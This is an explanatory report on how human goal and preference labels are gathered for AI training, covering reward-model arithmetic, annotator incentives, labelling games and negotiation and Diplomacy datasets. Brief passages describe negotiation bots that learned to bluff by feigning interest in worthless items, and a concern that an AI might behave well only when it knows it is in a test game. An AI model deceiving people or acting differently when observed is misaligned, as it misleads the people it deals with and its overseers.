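# Collecting human goals and preferences for AI training through games, incentives and verification

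## What a labelled goal or preference is, and why it is hard to check

Developers train many AI systems on labels, which are human judgements recorded about individual items. In this report, an annotator is anyone who supplies labels, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or a game player. Some labels state facts that a third party could confirm, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Others record what a person wants, what someone was trying to do, or which of two outputs is better. Chatbots depend heavily on this last kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping a language model's behaviour, annotators compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the language model.

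Nobody can check labels of goals and preferences against known correct answers. If an annotator reports that she prefers reply A, there is no way to look up whether she really does. People who collect these labels therefore use game rules, payments and checks to get sincere, careful answers. How well these methods can work depends on what the label is supposed to record.

### Goals, intents and preferences

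A goal is a state of affairs that a person wants to bring about or avoid. This definition follows *Different Degrees of Explicitness in Intentional Artifacts* by Strohmaier, Prettenhofer and Lux, which took it from software engineering. It doesn't specify how the person will achieve the goal. A goal label might read "this person wants to own a used car". Someone who searches online for "coughing up blood" presumably has a goal of avoidance, which is to make the symptom stop.

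An intent is the goal behind one particular act or message. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012) gives "General Motors" as a typical "navigational" query, where the searcher wants to reach a particular website, and "life in Kazakhstan" as a typical "informational" one. One goal can lead to many intents. Someone who wants to buy a car might look up a dealer's site on Monday and loan terms on Tuesday.

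A preference is a comparison, labelled in the form "reply A is better than reply B". *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the usual scales: five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie. Trainers often discard how much better the winning reply was and keep only which one won. Both replies may be wrong, since, as Lambert points out, the winner is only better than the alternative shown.

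### From comparisons to a score

A reward model turns a pile of such comparisons into a score for any single output. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each reply a hidden score r, its reward. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure.

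Training uses the formula in reverse, estimating the scores from the recorded comparisons. The loss for each comparison is −log P(winner preferred to loser), and training adjusts the scores to make the total loss small. If 100 annotators compare the same two replies and 90 choose A, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.90, so the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(90/10), or about 2.20.

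Now let some of the annotators stop reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this in the simplest possible way: on each item the annotator either attends, and the label follows the preference, or flips a coin. If 20 of the 100 flip coins, the 80 careful ones yield 72 votes for A and the coins yield another 10. That makes 82, and the fitted gap drops to ln(82/18), or 1.52. The same arithmetic for other shares, and for a more lopsided pair, gives this:

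| Share of coin-flip labels | Fitted gap when 90% of careful labels favour A | Fitted gap when 99% of careful labels favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 20% | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Random labels preserve the order of the two replies on average, unless every label is random, but they distort the distance between them. If a fifth of the labels are random, expected agreement on any pair can't exceed 90%, so a catastrophic reply and a merely poor one end up looking similar. (This is an idealisation, because a real reward model fits one function to many thousands of pairs.) Other kinds of noise distort the distances differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models a labeller who is less sensitive to all differences in quality, as though every pair were half as far apart. This labeller gets a pair right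 75% of the time if they would otherwise have got it right 90% of the time, and all gaps shrink in proportion.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a real model in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They replaced some of the labels in a public preference dataset with random draws from the rating scale, then trained reward models on it using a variant of the Bradley–Terry method that keeps the degrees of preference. On RewardBench, a test made of pairs with an agreed better answer, accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them random. Guessing gives 50%. Scores on parts of the test were less consistent than these averages. The model trained only on random labels still got 66.8% of the reasoning pairs right, so small differences deserve little trust.

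Random noise in labels does modest damage, and more data repairs some of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The results still showed the improvement trend that the theory predicts, but followed it somewhat less closely. The paper's proposed explanation is that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20% in many real preference datasets. If all of that noise were random, buying more labels would mostly solve the problem.

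But averaging only helps against errors that have no consistent direction. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) models labels that are reversed at a fixed rate. That rate can be recovered only if it is below one half, because a dataset with 60% of its labels reversed can't be distinguished, using the comparisons alone, from one with 40% reversed that came from people with the opposite preferences.

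### Two problems named in 2008

In 2008, Strohmaier and colleagues described two obstacles to studying people's goals using a log of some 20 million search queries that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. The *goal elicitation problem* is how to extract goals from the log at all, since no team of experts can read 20 million queries. The *goal verification problem* is that any goal inferred from a query remains a hypothesis, because the log was anonymous and tracking down the searchers to ask them would have been costly or impossible.

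Strohmaier and colleagues compare the queries "car miami" and "buy a used car in Miami". An outsider can attach a goal to the longer query with some confidence, but "car miami" might come from a buyer, a seller, or a tourist who wants to rent. They estimated that explicit queries like the longer one make up only 1.69% to 3.01% of the search log. Their test was strict, since a query had to contain a verb and fit the definition of a goal. They left open whether people prefer to be terse or had adapted to search engines that match keywords. They also trained a classifier on 98 hand-labelled queries, but only about half of the queries it picked out stated a goal. For example, it misclassified a misspelt search for the film *Saving Private Ryan* as a plan to save somebody.

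Explicit wording eases elicitation and leaves verification where it was. A journalist checking prices could also type "buy a used car in Miami".

Lewandowski and colleagues asked searchers about their own goals, using a short questionnaire given to 549 people who had just entered a query on a German search portal. They compared the answers with labels that crowdworkers had given to the same queries, and the two sets matched exactly for only 11% of queries. An exact match is a demanding standard, because a query could carry several labels at once, and agreement on single categories ran from 45% for navigational queries to 85% for local ones. The searchers' own answers were not always reliable. Some had typed a web address such as Facebook.com and then reported that they had no specific site in mind, and when Lewandowski and colleagues checked the answers against the wording of the queries,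 only 47% looked plausible. The questionnaire had faults of its own, and confusion probably explains a good deal of this, but that confusion is part of the problem, because even people who know their own goal have to translate it into somebody else's categories.

Users' behaviour provides a partial check on labels. When at least 90% of the clicks on a query went to the first result, both crowdworkers had labelled the query navigational 81% of the time. For commercial intent, judged by clicks on advertisements, the highest corresponding figure was 52%.

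### How bad labels arise

The principal–agent model is economists' standard model for paying someone whose effort is hidden, and Liu and colleagues apply it to annotation in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). A company offers a contract, and the annotator chooses a level of quality. Higher quality takes more effort, and the company sees only a noisy signal of the choice. The model includes the annotator's outside option, which is whatever they would gain by turning the contract down. It leaves out that an annotator may also care what the trained system ends up doing. With that added, the annotator weighs the reward, minus the effort, plus any value they place on how the label changes the system's behaviour.

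Careless labels follow from the first two terms. Suppose a comparison pays a flat 30 cents, and reading both replies carefully takes effort that the annotator values at 6 cents. The annotator then nets 24 cents by reading and 30 by guessing. Annotators can be careless without malice, and Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes. A careless label carries no information about the item, unless the annotator saves effort by copying a chatbot's verdict, in which case the label reflects the chatbot's leanings.

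Strategic labels come from the last term. An annotator may be asked which reply is more accurate but want the model to favour her party. She reads both replies carefully, then picks the one that favours her party. Because her labels all lean the same way, they shift the fitted score more than random labels would. In the example above, A still led by 0.85 after coin-flippers replaced half of the 100 annotators. If people who always choose B replace that half instead, A gets 45 votes and B leads.

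A label can also be sincere but answer a different question from the one asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each can be attentive, honest and perfectly consistent. Better pay would not have helped one respondent in the German survey, who was asked to describe the ideal result for the search they had just made and wrote "To select intelligently", apparently a comment on searching in general.

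Some labels don't reflect any judgement, which makes them hard to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them to the lack of a real opinion. Inattention is the obvious alternative explanation. They reply that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, which is a fair point, although passing a check only shows that someone was attentive at that moment. The difference matters in practice because paying annotators can make them more attentive but can't give them an opinion they don't have.

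Such inconsistencies don't simply cancel out, either. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied a second dataset, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be due to the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether dropping those annotators would produce a better reward model.

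### Incentives and verification

An incentive, such as a bonus or a score in a game, changes what the annotator wants to do, while verification, such as having an expert redo a sample of the work, checks what the annotator did. People often speak of the two together because each is weak alone. In the 30-cent example, suppose a check catches a guess with probability q and a caught guess earns nothing. Guessing is then worth 30 × (1 − q) cents on average, against 24 for reading, so reading is worth more once q exceeds 20%. If the pay doubles, that threshold falls to 10%. Higher pay without the check would go to guessers as well, and a check without the forfeit would let the collector discard bad labels but give annotators no reason to read.

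Collectors need a way to check labels without an answer key. They can mix in test questions whose answers they know, or score each annotator against the others, as the payment rules called peer prediction do. Liu and colleagues argue that expert review works poorly for preference labels because the expert and the annotator may legitimately differ. They propose testing whether each annotator's labels are consistent with one another. This test is well suited to catching annotators who answer at random, but it will pass those who consistently favour one side or always read "helpful" as "kind".

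### What kinds of evidence exist

Public games that collect goals or preferences show whether people will play and how many labels they produce, but they provide little evidence of accuracy because the players' real goals are unknown. If the organiser assigns the goal, accuracy can be measured against it, though the goal is no longer the player's own. Mathematical work proves which report is best for an annotator with assumed motives and beliefs. It does not show whether real annotators fit those assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a payment or an instruction, but they need tasks with known answers to score accuracy, so we can only infer whether the results also hold for matters of taste.

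Reports from working projects show that a given form of cheating happens. They are poor guides to how often it happens, because they include only the cases somebody caught and little of the record is public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Tests of detectors measure how many bad labels a method catches when the tester already knows which labels are bad, usually because the tester made them.

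## Public games that collected goals and preferences

Unpaid players have supplied labels in large numbers since 2003, when Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University put the ESP Game online. It was an early game with a purpose, which is a game that produces useful data as a side effect of play. Its players described images, which are easier to collect data about than preferences because whether a picture shows a dog is a matter of fact. Designers who later wanted to collect goals and preferences still started from its rules.

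### The ESP Game and three templates

The ESP Game (short for extrasensory perception) pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Neither can see what the other types. Each enters words until both have entered the same word, not necessarily at the same moment. That word becomes a label for the image, both players score, and a new image appears. A session lasts two and a half minutes and covers up to 15 images. Some images have "taboo" words from earlier matches, which players may not type. If "dog" is taboo, for example, later pairs have to agree on a different word, such as "collar". When no partner is free, the game replays an earlier player's recorded guesses.

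Players try to type the same word as their partner, without being asked to be accurate. This still produces accurate words because the image is the only thing they share, so the easiest way to match is to describe it. A match is also a partial check, since two people chose the word independently.

By July 2008, about 200,000 players had supplied more than 50 million labels, or about 250 each. Many apparently kept playing until they reached a new rank. The game had five ranks, and 42% of players had total scores within 5,000 points of a cutoff between ranks, although those ranges covered less than 2% of the possible scores.

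Points also give players a reason to hurry, which can produce labels that are correct but nearly useless. Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin (2009) point out in *Learning Consensus Opinion* that quick matches earned more in the ESP Game, which favours short, obvious words such as the main colours in the picture.

Von Ahn and his colleague Laura Dabbish later sorted the ESP Game and its successors into three templates. They called the ESP Game's own rule output agreement: both players get the same input, they can't communicate, and they win by producing the same output. (Two players who had arranged to type "a" for every image would also win, which is one reason to pair strangers at random.)

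TagATune, a game about sound by Edith Law, uses a rule called input agreement. Each player hears a clip, which may or may not be the same as the partner's. They type descriptions that they can both read. Each then decides whether the clips are the same, and they score only if both are right. The game chose the clips, so it can check the answers. A player who describes a drum solo as "slow piano" misleads the partner, and both lose the points. If both players guessed, they would both be right a quarter of the time, so the designers recommend points that grow with a streak of correct rounds and drop to zero after a miss.

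In an inversion-problem game, one player describes and the other guesses. In Verbosity, the describer sees a word such as "milk" and enters facts about it, such as "it is white". The guesser sees only the facts and tries to name the word, while the describer marks each guess as hot or cold. Both players win when the guesser gets the word, which is unlikely if the facts are wrong or incomplete. Players can swap roles after each round, because one role is often more fun than the other.

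These rules are hard to adapt to goals and preferences because they check the players' success against a fact already stored in the software. In TagATune that fact is whether the clips match, and in Verbosity it is the word. No game has such a fact about what a player wants, so the designer must either assign the goal or rely on whether players agree with one another.

### Everyday goals and search intents

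Common Consensus, which Lieberman, Smith and Teeters introduced in 2007, relied on agreement. MIT Media Lab's *CommonConsensus* describes the game as a way to collect and validate commonsense knowledge about everyday goals. The laboratory wanted software that could recognise a user's goal, work out the steps towards it, and answer questions about when and where a goal is likely to come up or how long it takes to achieve.

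The game's format came from *Family Feud*, an American television show in which contestants try to name the most popular answers to a survey question. The game built its questions from a list of goals and a list of question templates. Players competed by typing as many one-word answers as they could. According to *Ready Player One! Eliciting Diverse Knowledge Using A Configurable Game* (Balayn, He and colleagues, 2022), the score depended on how many players had given the same answer.

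If the game asks why somebody would hold a dinner party, "friends" and "food" will score well. A player who once held one to impress her boss gains little by saying so, because few others will think of it. The game therefore records what players believe people generally want. This was roughly the MIT group's aim, since a program that has to guess a stranger's goal needs the common answers first. But "validating" an answer means only showing that it is popular, and a goal that people are embarrassed to mention may be much more common than its score suggests.

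Rodosthenous and Michael report in *A Hybrid Approach to Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition* that Common Consensus had a test run with few players and gathered about 550 unique answers. Their own game, Robot Trainer, used a stricter check. Players read a very short story, such as one about a little triangle that was limping, and built a rule that would let a robot answer a question about it, such as "limping implies injured". A reasoning program then applied the rule, and the player earned points if the program answered correctly. The game had 799 players over 153 days. However, the most points went to players who confirmed somebody else's contribution, so agreement was still a strong incentive. The check also works only because the story question has a right answer, and a question like "why would you hold a dinner party?" doesn't have one.

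The game Intentions instead assigned the goal. *Intentions* (Law, Mityagin and Chickering, 2009) presents the design principles for a game about the intent behind search queries, motivated by the cost of labelling queries by hand. Microsoft's patent application *Associating User-Defined Descriptions with Objects*, whose inventors include all three researchers, gives the rules of what is very probably the same game.

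In this input-agreement game, each of two players receives a question, such as "What is the cost of Drug A?", and types a search query that would answer it. Both players then see the search results for both queries, and each decides whether they received the same question. Both earn the reward if both are right. Otherwise, neither does, and the round yields no usable data.

When the players had the same intent and both said so, the system links their queries to that intent, or strengthens any existing link. When they had different intents and both noticed, it weakens any link between one player's intent and the other's query. The system can also give more weight to players with a good reputation.

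The difficulty depends on how the game picks its questions. Two players with the same intent may see different wordings, such as "What is the cost of Drug A?" and "How much does Drug A cost?", so they have to compare what the questions mean. In an easy mismatch, one player's question is about a drug and the other's is about a film. In a hard one, one question is about the price of tickets for a particular match and the other is about the result of that match, and the players have to notice from the search results that they are looking for different information. The game can adjust the mix of easy and hard questions according to how many mistakes the players have made, to keep it enjoyable.

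This avoids the verification problem that Strohmaier and colleagues found in the AOL log, because the intent is recorded before the player types anything. But the labels show which queries people type for a given intent, while a search engine has to do the reverse and infer the intent from a query.

In the "car miami" example, suppose that 30% of players told to rent a car in Miami type that query, as do 10% of those told to buy one. If equal numbers of real searchers want to rent and to buy, someone who types "car miami" has a 75% chance of being a renter. If buyers outnumber renters nine to one, the chance falls to 25%. The game can measure the 30% and the 10%, but not the ratio of renters to buyers among real searchers, because the designers decided how often to hand out each intent.

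Players also aren't actually worried about Drug A, and a player could paste the question into the search box word for word. The results would serve the partner well, but the label would reveal little about how people search. In *Collecting ground truth data for query intent* (2012), participants instead labelled their own past queries by what they had hoped to find. This method restores the real goal but loses the check, and the German survey by Lewandowski and colleagues did the same.

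### Guessing what a partner would prefer

In Matchin, a game by Hacker and von Ahn, two players see the same pair of pictures, and each clicks on the one they think their partner would prefer. Both score if they choose the same picture. *Matchin* (2009) acknowledges that players are asked what a random person would like rather than what they like themselves. The game attracted tens of thousands of players and collected millions of judgements, which its designers combined into a single ranking of all the pictures.

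The substitution makes the scoring fair, since a player who guesses the partner's taste has done what the rules ask, but it also changes the labels. Suppose 70 of 100 players prefer picture A and 30 prefer picture B. If everyone clicked on their own favourite, a Bradley–Terry model would fit a gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85, between the two pictures' scores. If half of those who prefer B realise they are in the minority and click on A to earn points, the count becomes 85 to 15 and the gap roughly doubles to 1.73. Annotators who guess the majority therefore widen the gaps between scores and hide some of the minority's preferences, whereas annotators who choose at random narrow the gaps.

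*Matchin* reports that a player's choices on a specially chosen set of pictures were enough to predict the player's gender with high probability. If everyone had been guessing the taste of the same average person, men and women should have made similar choices. Perhaps players fell back on their own taste when they had no idea of their partner's, or perhaps men and women hold different views about what other people like. We can't tell which from the clicks alone. Either way, the ranking depends on who played, which matters to anyone who wants to train a system on such data.

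Picture This, a Microsoft game from the same year, asked players for their own opinions but gave them points only for agreeing with each other. In the rules Bennett and colleagues describe, two players see a search query, such as "microphone", and the same images in different orders. Each picks the image that best fits the query. The first round shows three images. If the players agree, they earn as many points as there are images, and the next round has one more image, up to nine. If they disagree, they earn nothing, and the next round has one fewer, down to two. A game ends after two minutes or at 100 points. Players who had signed in could exchange their points for T-shirts, music, software or computer hardware.

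The scoring also discourages random clicking. A match on k images earns k points, but someone who clicks at random matches an independent partner only once in k rounds on average, so random clicking earns an average of one point per round however many images there are. A pair who agree 60% of the time on five images average three points each. Bennett and colleagues still worried about automated players that click at random but very fast, and with reason, since the site had discussion boards devoted to cheating at its games. They added puzzles that are hard for software, monitoring for automated play, and queries with one obviously best image to flag anyone who chose wrongly.

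In 34 days the game collected about 18 million preferences on 427 queries. This figure counts pairs of images rather than clicks, so a player who picks one image out of nine adds eight preferences. The yield is still large, at more than 40,000 comparisons per query for sets of only 50 images.

Players can choose "no good image" when even the best image in a round is bad. The system treats this answer as a preference for an imaginary neutral image over every image on the screen, and an ordinary choice as a preference for the chosen image over the neutral one. The neutral image gives the scale a zero point it would otherwise lack. Bennett and colleagues gave the option no points, even when both players choose it, because two cheats could otherwise have chosen it every time. A player who thinks all the images are poor but wants the T-shirt therefore does better to pick one anyway, which makes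 the images look better than people thought they were.

Bennett and colleagues argue that players who want prizes will give their actual opinion, because it is a good way to reach agreement. This is right for players with ordinary tastes, but those with unusual tastes do better by guessing what most people would choose, which is the question players answer in Matchin. When no human partner turned up within a few seconds, players were paired with a program instead. It chose images according to the preferences collected so far, so its partners earned points for agreeing with the existing consensus.

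How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Bennett and colleagues wanted to rank search results to suit users as a whole, and a bias towards the majority does little harm in the top places of such a ranking. It would do more harm if they had wanted to find out how far people disagree.

### Labels in place of advertisements

*GameLabel-10K* (2024) uses planted test questions instead of agreement between players. Unlike in the earlier projects, the labelling is separate from the gameplay. Its researchers worked with the developer of Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game about historical wars. Like many mobile games, it offers "reward ads", which give players in-game currency for watching an advertisement. The project replaced some of these ads with labelling.

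Players who agreed to take part saw a slideshow of instructions, then received a prompt with two images and picked one of the images. The prompts came from a public collection of 100,000, of which 30,000 remained after filtering for inappropriate words. An image generator called Flux-Schnell produced two images for each remaining prompt. The players' choices were meant for fine-tuning image generators, which often fail to follow their prompts.

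In one early trial, players could declare a tie. Some did so by default even when one image was clearly better, so the researchers removed the option and let several players label the same pair instead. Another early trial showed four images at once, but this failed because players on phones couldn't make out details such as warped hands.

In a planted pair, one image came from the prompt shown and the other from an entirely different one, so the right choice was clear. New players started on planted pairs. Those who did well gradually saw fewer of them, while those who did badly permanently lost access and went back to watching advertisements. Players labelled five pairs at a time and received currency according to their accuracy, measured only on the planted pairs.

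Over three weeks, 188 players gave more than 16,000 labels. About 6,000 of those were on planted pairs, which left just under 10,000 usable labels on roughly 6,800 pairs. The average player got 74% of the planted pairs right. Weighted by label, the figure was 83%, because the system removed weak players early and the accurate ones supplied most of the labels. By the project's own estimate, it cost about $8 in lost advertising revenue. If each batch of five labels replaced one advertisement, that comes to about a quarter of a cent per advertisement.

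The $8 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the work of building the system and any harm to the game's economy from handing out extra currency. The researchers tried to measure that harm, but the game's revenue fluctuated too much for a significant result. The figure does support the claim that an advertisement slot in a game like this brings in so little money that almost any use of the label would be worth as much.

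An accuracy of 83% still allows for a lot of guessing, since guessing alone gives 50%. If players who read the prompt always get a planted pair right, and players who don't read it guess at random, then 83% means that players read the prompt about two thirds of the time. On an ordinary pair where 90% of careful players would favour one image, that much guessing would cut the fitted gap from 2.20 to about 1.17. The researchers suspect that many players didn't read the prompts properly, and they suggest a timer to prevent people from answering too fast. The 83% may also be slightly too high, because the same planted pairs were used to measure players' accuracy and to decide who was allowed to stay.

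A deeper limitation is that the pay rewarded attention regardless of taste. A player who looked carefully at every pair, but always chose the left image when both fitted the prompt, would have earned the full reward. Even a glance would usually have been enough to spot an image made from another prompt. If neither image stood out, the pair was probably real and the choice earned nothing. The researchers chose this design deliberately, to filter out incompetent players while leaving room for artistic interpretation. It did leave that room, but it gave players no reward for thinking about the real pairs, whose labels were the purpose of the exercise.

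Most players probably gave their honest opinion, since once they had looked at the images, an honest click took no more effort than a dishonest one, but the published evidence for this is thin. More than 1,100 pairs received several labels, but the paper doesn't report how often those labels agreed. Its main evidence of quality on ordinary pairs is the researchers' own inspection. They found that players caught most images with physically impossible contents, such as people inside walls, and struggled with prompts that named obscure celebrities, historical figures or unfamiliar art styles. These findings concern whether an image matches its prompt, which people can judge correctly or incorrectly, and don't show whether players' aesthetic choices were sincere. The instructions may not even have called for aesthetic choices, because players were told to select the image that best matched the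 prompt.

### Whose preferences a game records

The games collected very different amounts of data. Picture This, which offered prizes and had the support of a large company's website, gathered about half a million comparisons a day, while Common Consensus gathered some 550 answers in its test run. Turning a task into a game doesn't guarantee many players. Successful games are also more likely to be written up and remembered than games nobody played, so the published figures are probably higher than a new project should expect.

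The figures are also hard to compare. Balayn and colleagues collected more than 150,000 statements of commonsense knowledge from 2,430 rounds of a guessing game called FindItOut, or about 60 statements a round. The system derived many statements from each question and from the cards a player turned over after hearing the answer. The 125 players came from a crowdsourcing platform, so the result is weak evidence of whether the public would play for fun.

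The labels reflect the people who chose to play, who are rarely representative of a wider population. Nearly three quarters of Robot Trainer's players were in Asia. *GameLabel-10K* speculated that players of a war game would know more history than most gamers, which might help with some prompts. The project stored only an anonymous identifier and a labelling record for each player, so nobody can test this idea or correct for a skew.

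Participation in the same dataset was uneven. Sixteen of the 188 players made nearly half of the labels, around 500 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 50. One player labelled over 2,000 pairs. In training a reward model on the pooled labels, that player's taste would count about as much as that of forty ordinary players combined. Agreement between partners, as in Picture This, would not have prevented this imbalance, but a cap on labels per player would have.

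*User-Centered Design of a Social Game to Tag Music* describes Herd It, a Facebook game in which several people described the same song at the same time. Different listeners often describe a song differently, so the game also collected personal information about each player. Its designers could then group answers from people with similar backgrounds or personalities and tailor search results to each group, instead of averaging all the answers together. This reduces players' privacy, as Matchin's success at guessing gender from a few clicks suggests, and the method still relies on players to describe the song truthfully.

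High agreement between players is weak evidence that their stated preferences are true. *GameLabel-10K* cites an earlier Facebook game in which players labelled the emotions in videos. Their agreement reached 0.702 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is encouraging for emotions, which other people can often see. But two players who agree about which picture is prettier may share a taste or may both have guessed the popular answer, and their clicks are the same either way.

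### Proposals from AI alignment researchers

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, have also proposed games. In 2022, the company Encultured AI announced that it would build a video game. *Announcing Encultured AI* argues that a game world where many people were having fun in different ways would be a good place to test new AI systems. If an experimental AI spoiled the game, by wrecking things players had built or changing the culture in ways they disliked, it probably shouldn't operate unsupervised in the real world. The company hoped eventually to challenge leading laboratories to have their systems play in a way that humans would end up endorsing.

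In this plan, players would show their preferences by whether they still enjoyed themselves, not by filling in labels. Enjoyment is harder to fake than a click, but also harder to interpret, since people stop enjoying a game for many reasons. Readers raised two main objections. The first was that an AI able to recognise that it was in a game might behave well there and differently elsewhere. The second came from a commenter with several failed game projects behind him, who found plenty about AI on the company's website but almost nothing about what players would do. He put the chance that the team would give up within a year at around 80%, though another reader pointed out that the team included a game developer. Two years later, a reader commented that the company had moved to healthcare and asked for a post-mortem.

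A more modest proposal, in a forum post titled *Idea*, would have produced labels directly. It called for a dataset of choices facing an AI with superhuman abilities, because existing preference data covers only what present systems can do. For example, the dataset would label asking people what they want and explaining a plan's likely consequences as good behaviour, and giving technically correct but misleading descriptions as bad. The author expected the writing to be dull, and most of the people able to do it were already busy with alignment research, so the post suggested running it as a forum quest game, a kind of collaborative story. Players would control the AI, propose actions and rank them, and "quest masters" would narrate the result of the top-ranked action.

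The ranking would be a preference label. The story would give players a reason to think about consequences before they voted, but also a reason to vote for whatever made the best story. One commenter noted that people who pretend to be a superintelligent AI still draw on human situations and responses, so the data might not apply to a real one. Another, who worked on such datasets at OpenAI, recommended building a tiny version first and switching early to paid labellers. A third also favoured contractors over volunteers. Nobody in the discussion reported starting the game.

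## Games in which the player's goal is assigned or declared

Researchers can learn a player's goal without guessing by assigning it before play starts, as the search game Intentions did, or by asking players to record their goal as they act. Either way, the label comes from the person who has the goal, which avoids the goal verification problem and lets researchers measure how often an onlooker guesses wrong. The accuracy of a recorded goal still depends on the player's honesty and self-knowledge.

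### Private values in a bargaining game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) assigned each player a goal by giving them a private list of item values. Pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by typing messages to each other. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each worker, but the two had different values for the items. Some items were worth points to both, so they could never both score 10.

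Ana and Ben are dividing a pool of one book, two hats and three balls. Ana values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing, while Ben values the book at 1, each ball at 3 and the hats at nothing. If Ana takes the book and the hats, she scores 10 and Ben scores 9. Because Ben doesn't know her values, Ana could demand the balls, then give them up in return for the book, and Ben would think he had won a concession. Anyone reading the transcript would think so too, but the list of values shows that the balls were worth nothing to her.

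Some of the bots that Lewis and colleagues trained on this data to maximise points used the same bluff. They feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could concede it later, although nobody had programmed them to deceive. The researchers could identify the bluff because they had a record of what each item was worth to the bot.

The dataset holds 5,808 dialogues averaging about 50 words each. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. If both partners received the base pay, collecting the dialogues cost about $1,740 before bonuses and platform fees. To get careful workers at this price, the researchers admitted only people in the United States with at least 5,000 earlier tasks and a 95% approval rating.

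It is less clear how much the workers cared about their assigned goals. Both players scored zero if they gave up after ten turns or entered conflicting versions of the deal, so neither could score lower by agreeing than by failing to agree. Yet only 80.1% of the dialogues ended in agreement. Some of the failures were probably mistakes, but the pay also gave workers no incentive to agree once a maximal score was out of reach, since they earned the same 15 cents for 6 points as for none.

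People were also willing to give up points when a bot bargained hard. They reached a deal 76.5% of the time with a bot that imitated human negotiators, but 57.2% of the time with the bot trained most heavily to maximise its score. They may have cared more about fairness than about points, or lost patience. Whatever the reason, the recorded point values did not fully describe what these people wanted.

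### Marking lies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used the game to collect declared intentions. Senders marked each message as honest or deceptive, and receivers marked whether they believed it. The dataset covers 12 games, each lasting over a month, with 84 players and 17,289 messages.

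The sender's mark matters because researchers can't identify a lie from the moves alone. A player might sincerely promise to leave Serbia alone, then change her mind and break the promise without ever having lied. The sender also has little reason to mislead the researchers, as long as opponents never see the mark.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) used similar labels in 24 games that mixed people with Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing AI from Meta. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. People sent one another 2,276 messages, 45 of them deliberate lies by the sender's own account. Receivers suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were among the 45. The published counts give this breakdown:

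| | Receiver suspected a lie | Receiver did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marked a lie | 5 | 40 |
| Sender did not | 157 | 2,074 |

Receivers missed 89% of the lies, and 97% of their suspicions were wrong. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies on average, and five or more about one time in five. These figures are therefore not good evidence that players could spot lies at all.

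The receivers still judged 91% of messages correctly, but they would have been right 98% of the time if they had believed every message. When most messages are honest, an onlooker's overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether they can recognise the rare dishonest one. The sample of 45 lies is small, though, and includes only those that players admitted to.

People also suspected Cicero's messages more often than those from other people (14.4% versus 7.1%), although the researchers detected more broken commitments by humans. An onlooker who labelled lies by how suspicious the sender seemed would therefore have blamed the wrong party more often.

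*Should I Trust You?* (2025) tests whether software can detect lies better than the receivers can, using examples from the dataset of Peskov and colleagues. Its method correctly flagged a message in which Austria told another player that Germany was "ripe for the taking". Austria then failed to support the attack on Kiel that it had proposed. The method missed a lie from Germany because it mistranslated the message into logical form, but an ordinary language model caught it. Scoring either system requires the senders' marks, because a detector trained and tested on receivers' suspicions would learn to reproduce the receivers' mistakes.

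### What commenters meant and what readers perceived

Liars try to be misread, but most people who comment publicly on Facebook presumably want to be understood. Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, surveyed 9,174 people who had started a public conversation there and 7,129 who had replied to one. The starters rated how far they had meant to share a fact, share an opinion, ask for facts, ask for opinions or make a joke. The repliers rated the comment they had answered on the same five goals, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("definitely").

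Repliers saw opinions more often than starters intended to share them. The average rating for sharing an opinion was 3.8 among repliers and 3.4 among starters. Repliers also overestimated how often starters were asking for facts (2.7 against 2.4) or opinions (2.8 against 2.4), but not how often they were sharing facts. Repliers' answers clustered more in the middle of the scale, as one would expect from people guessing at someone else's purpose.

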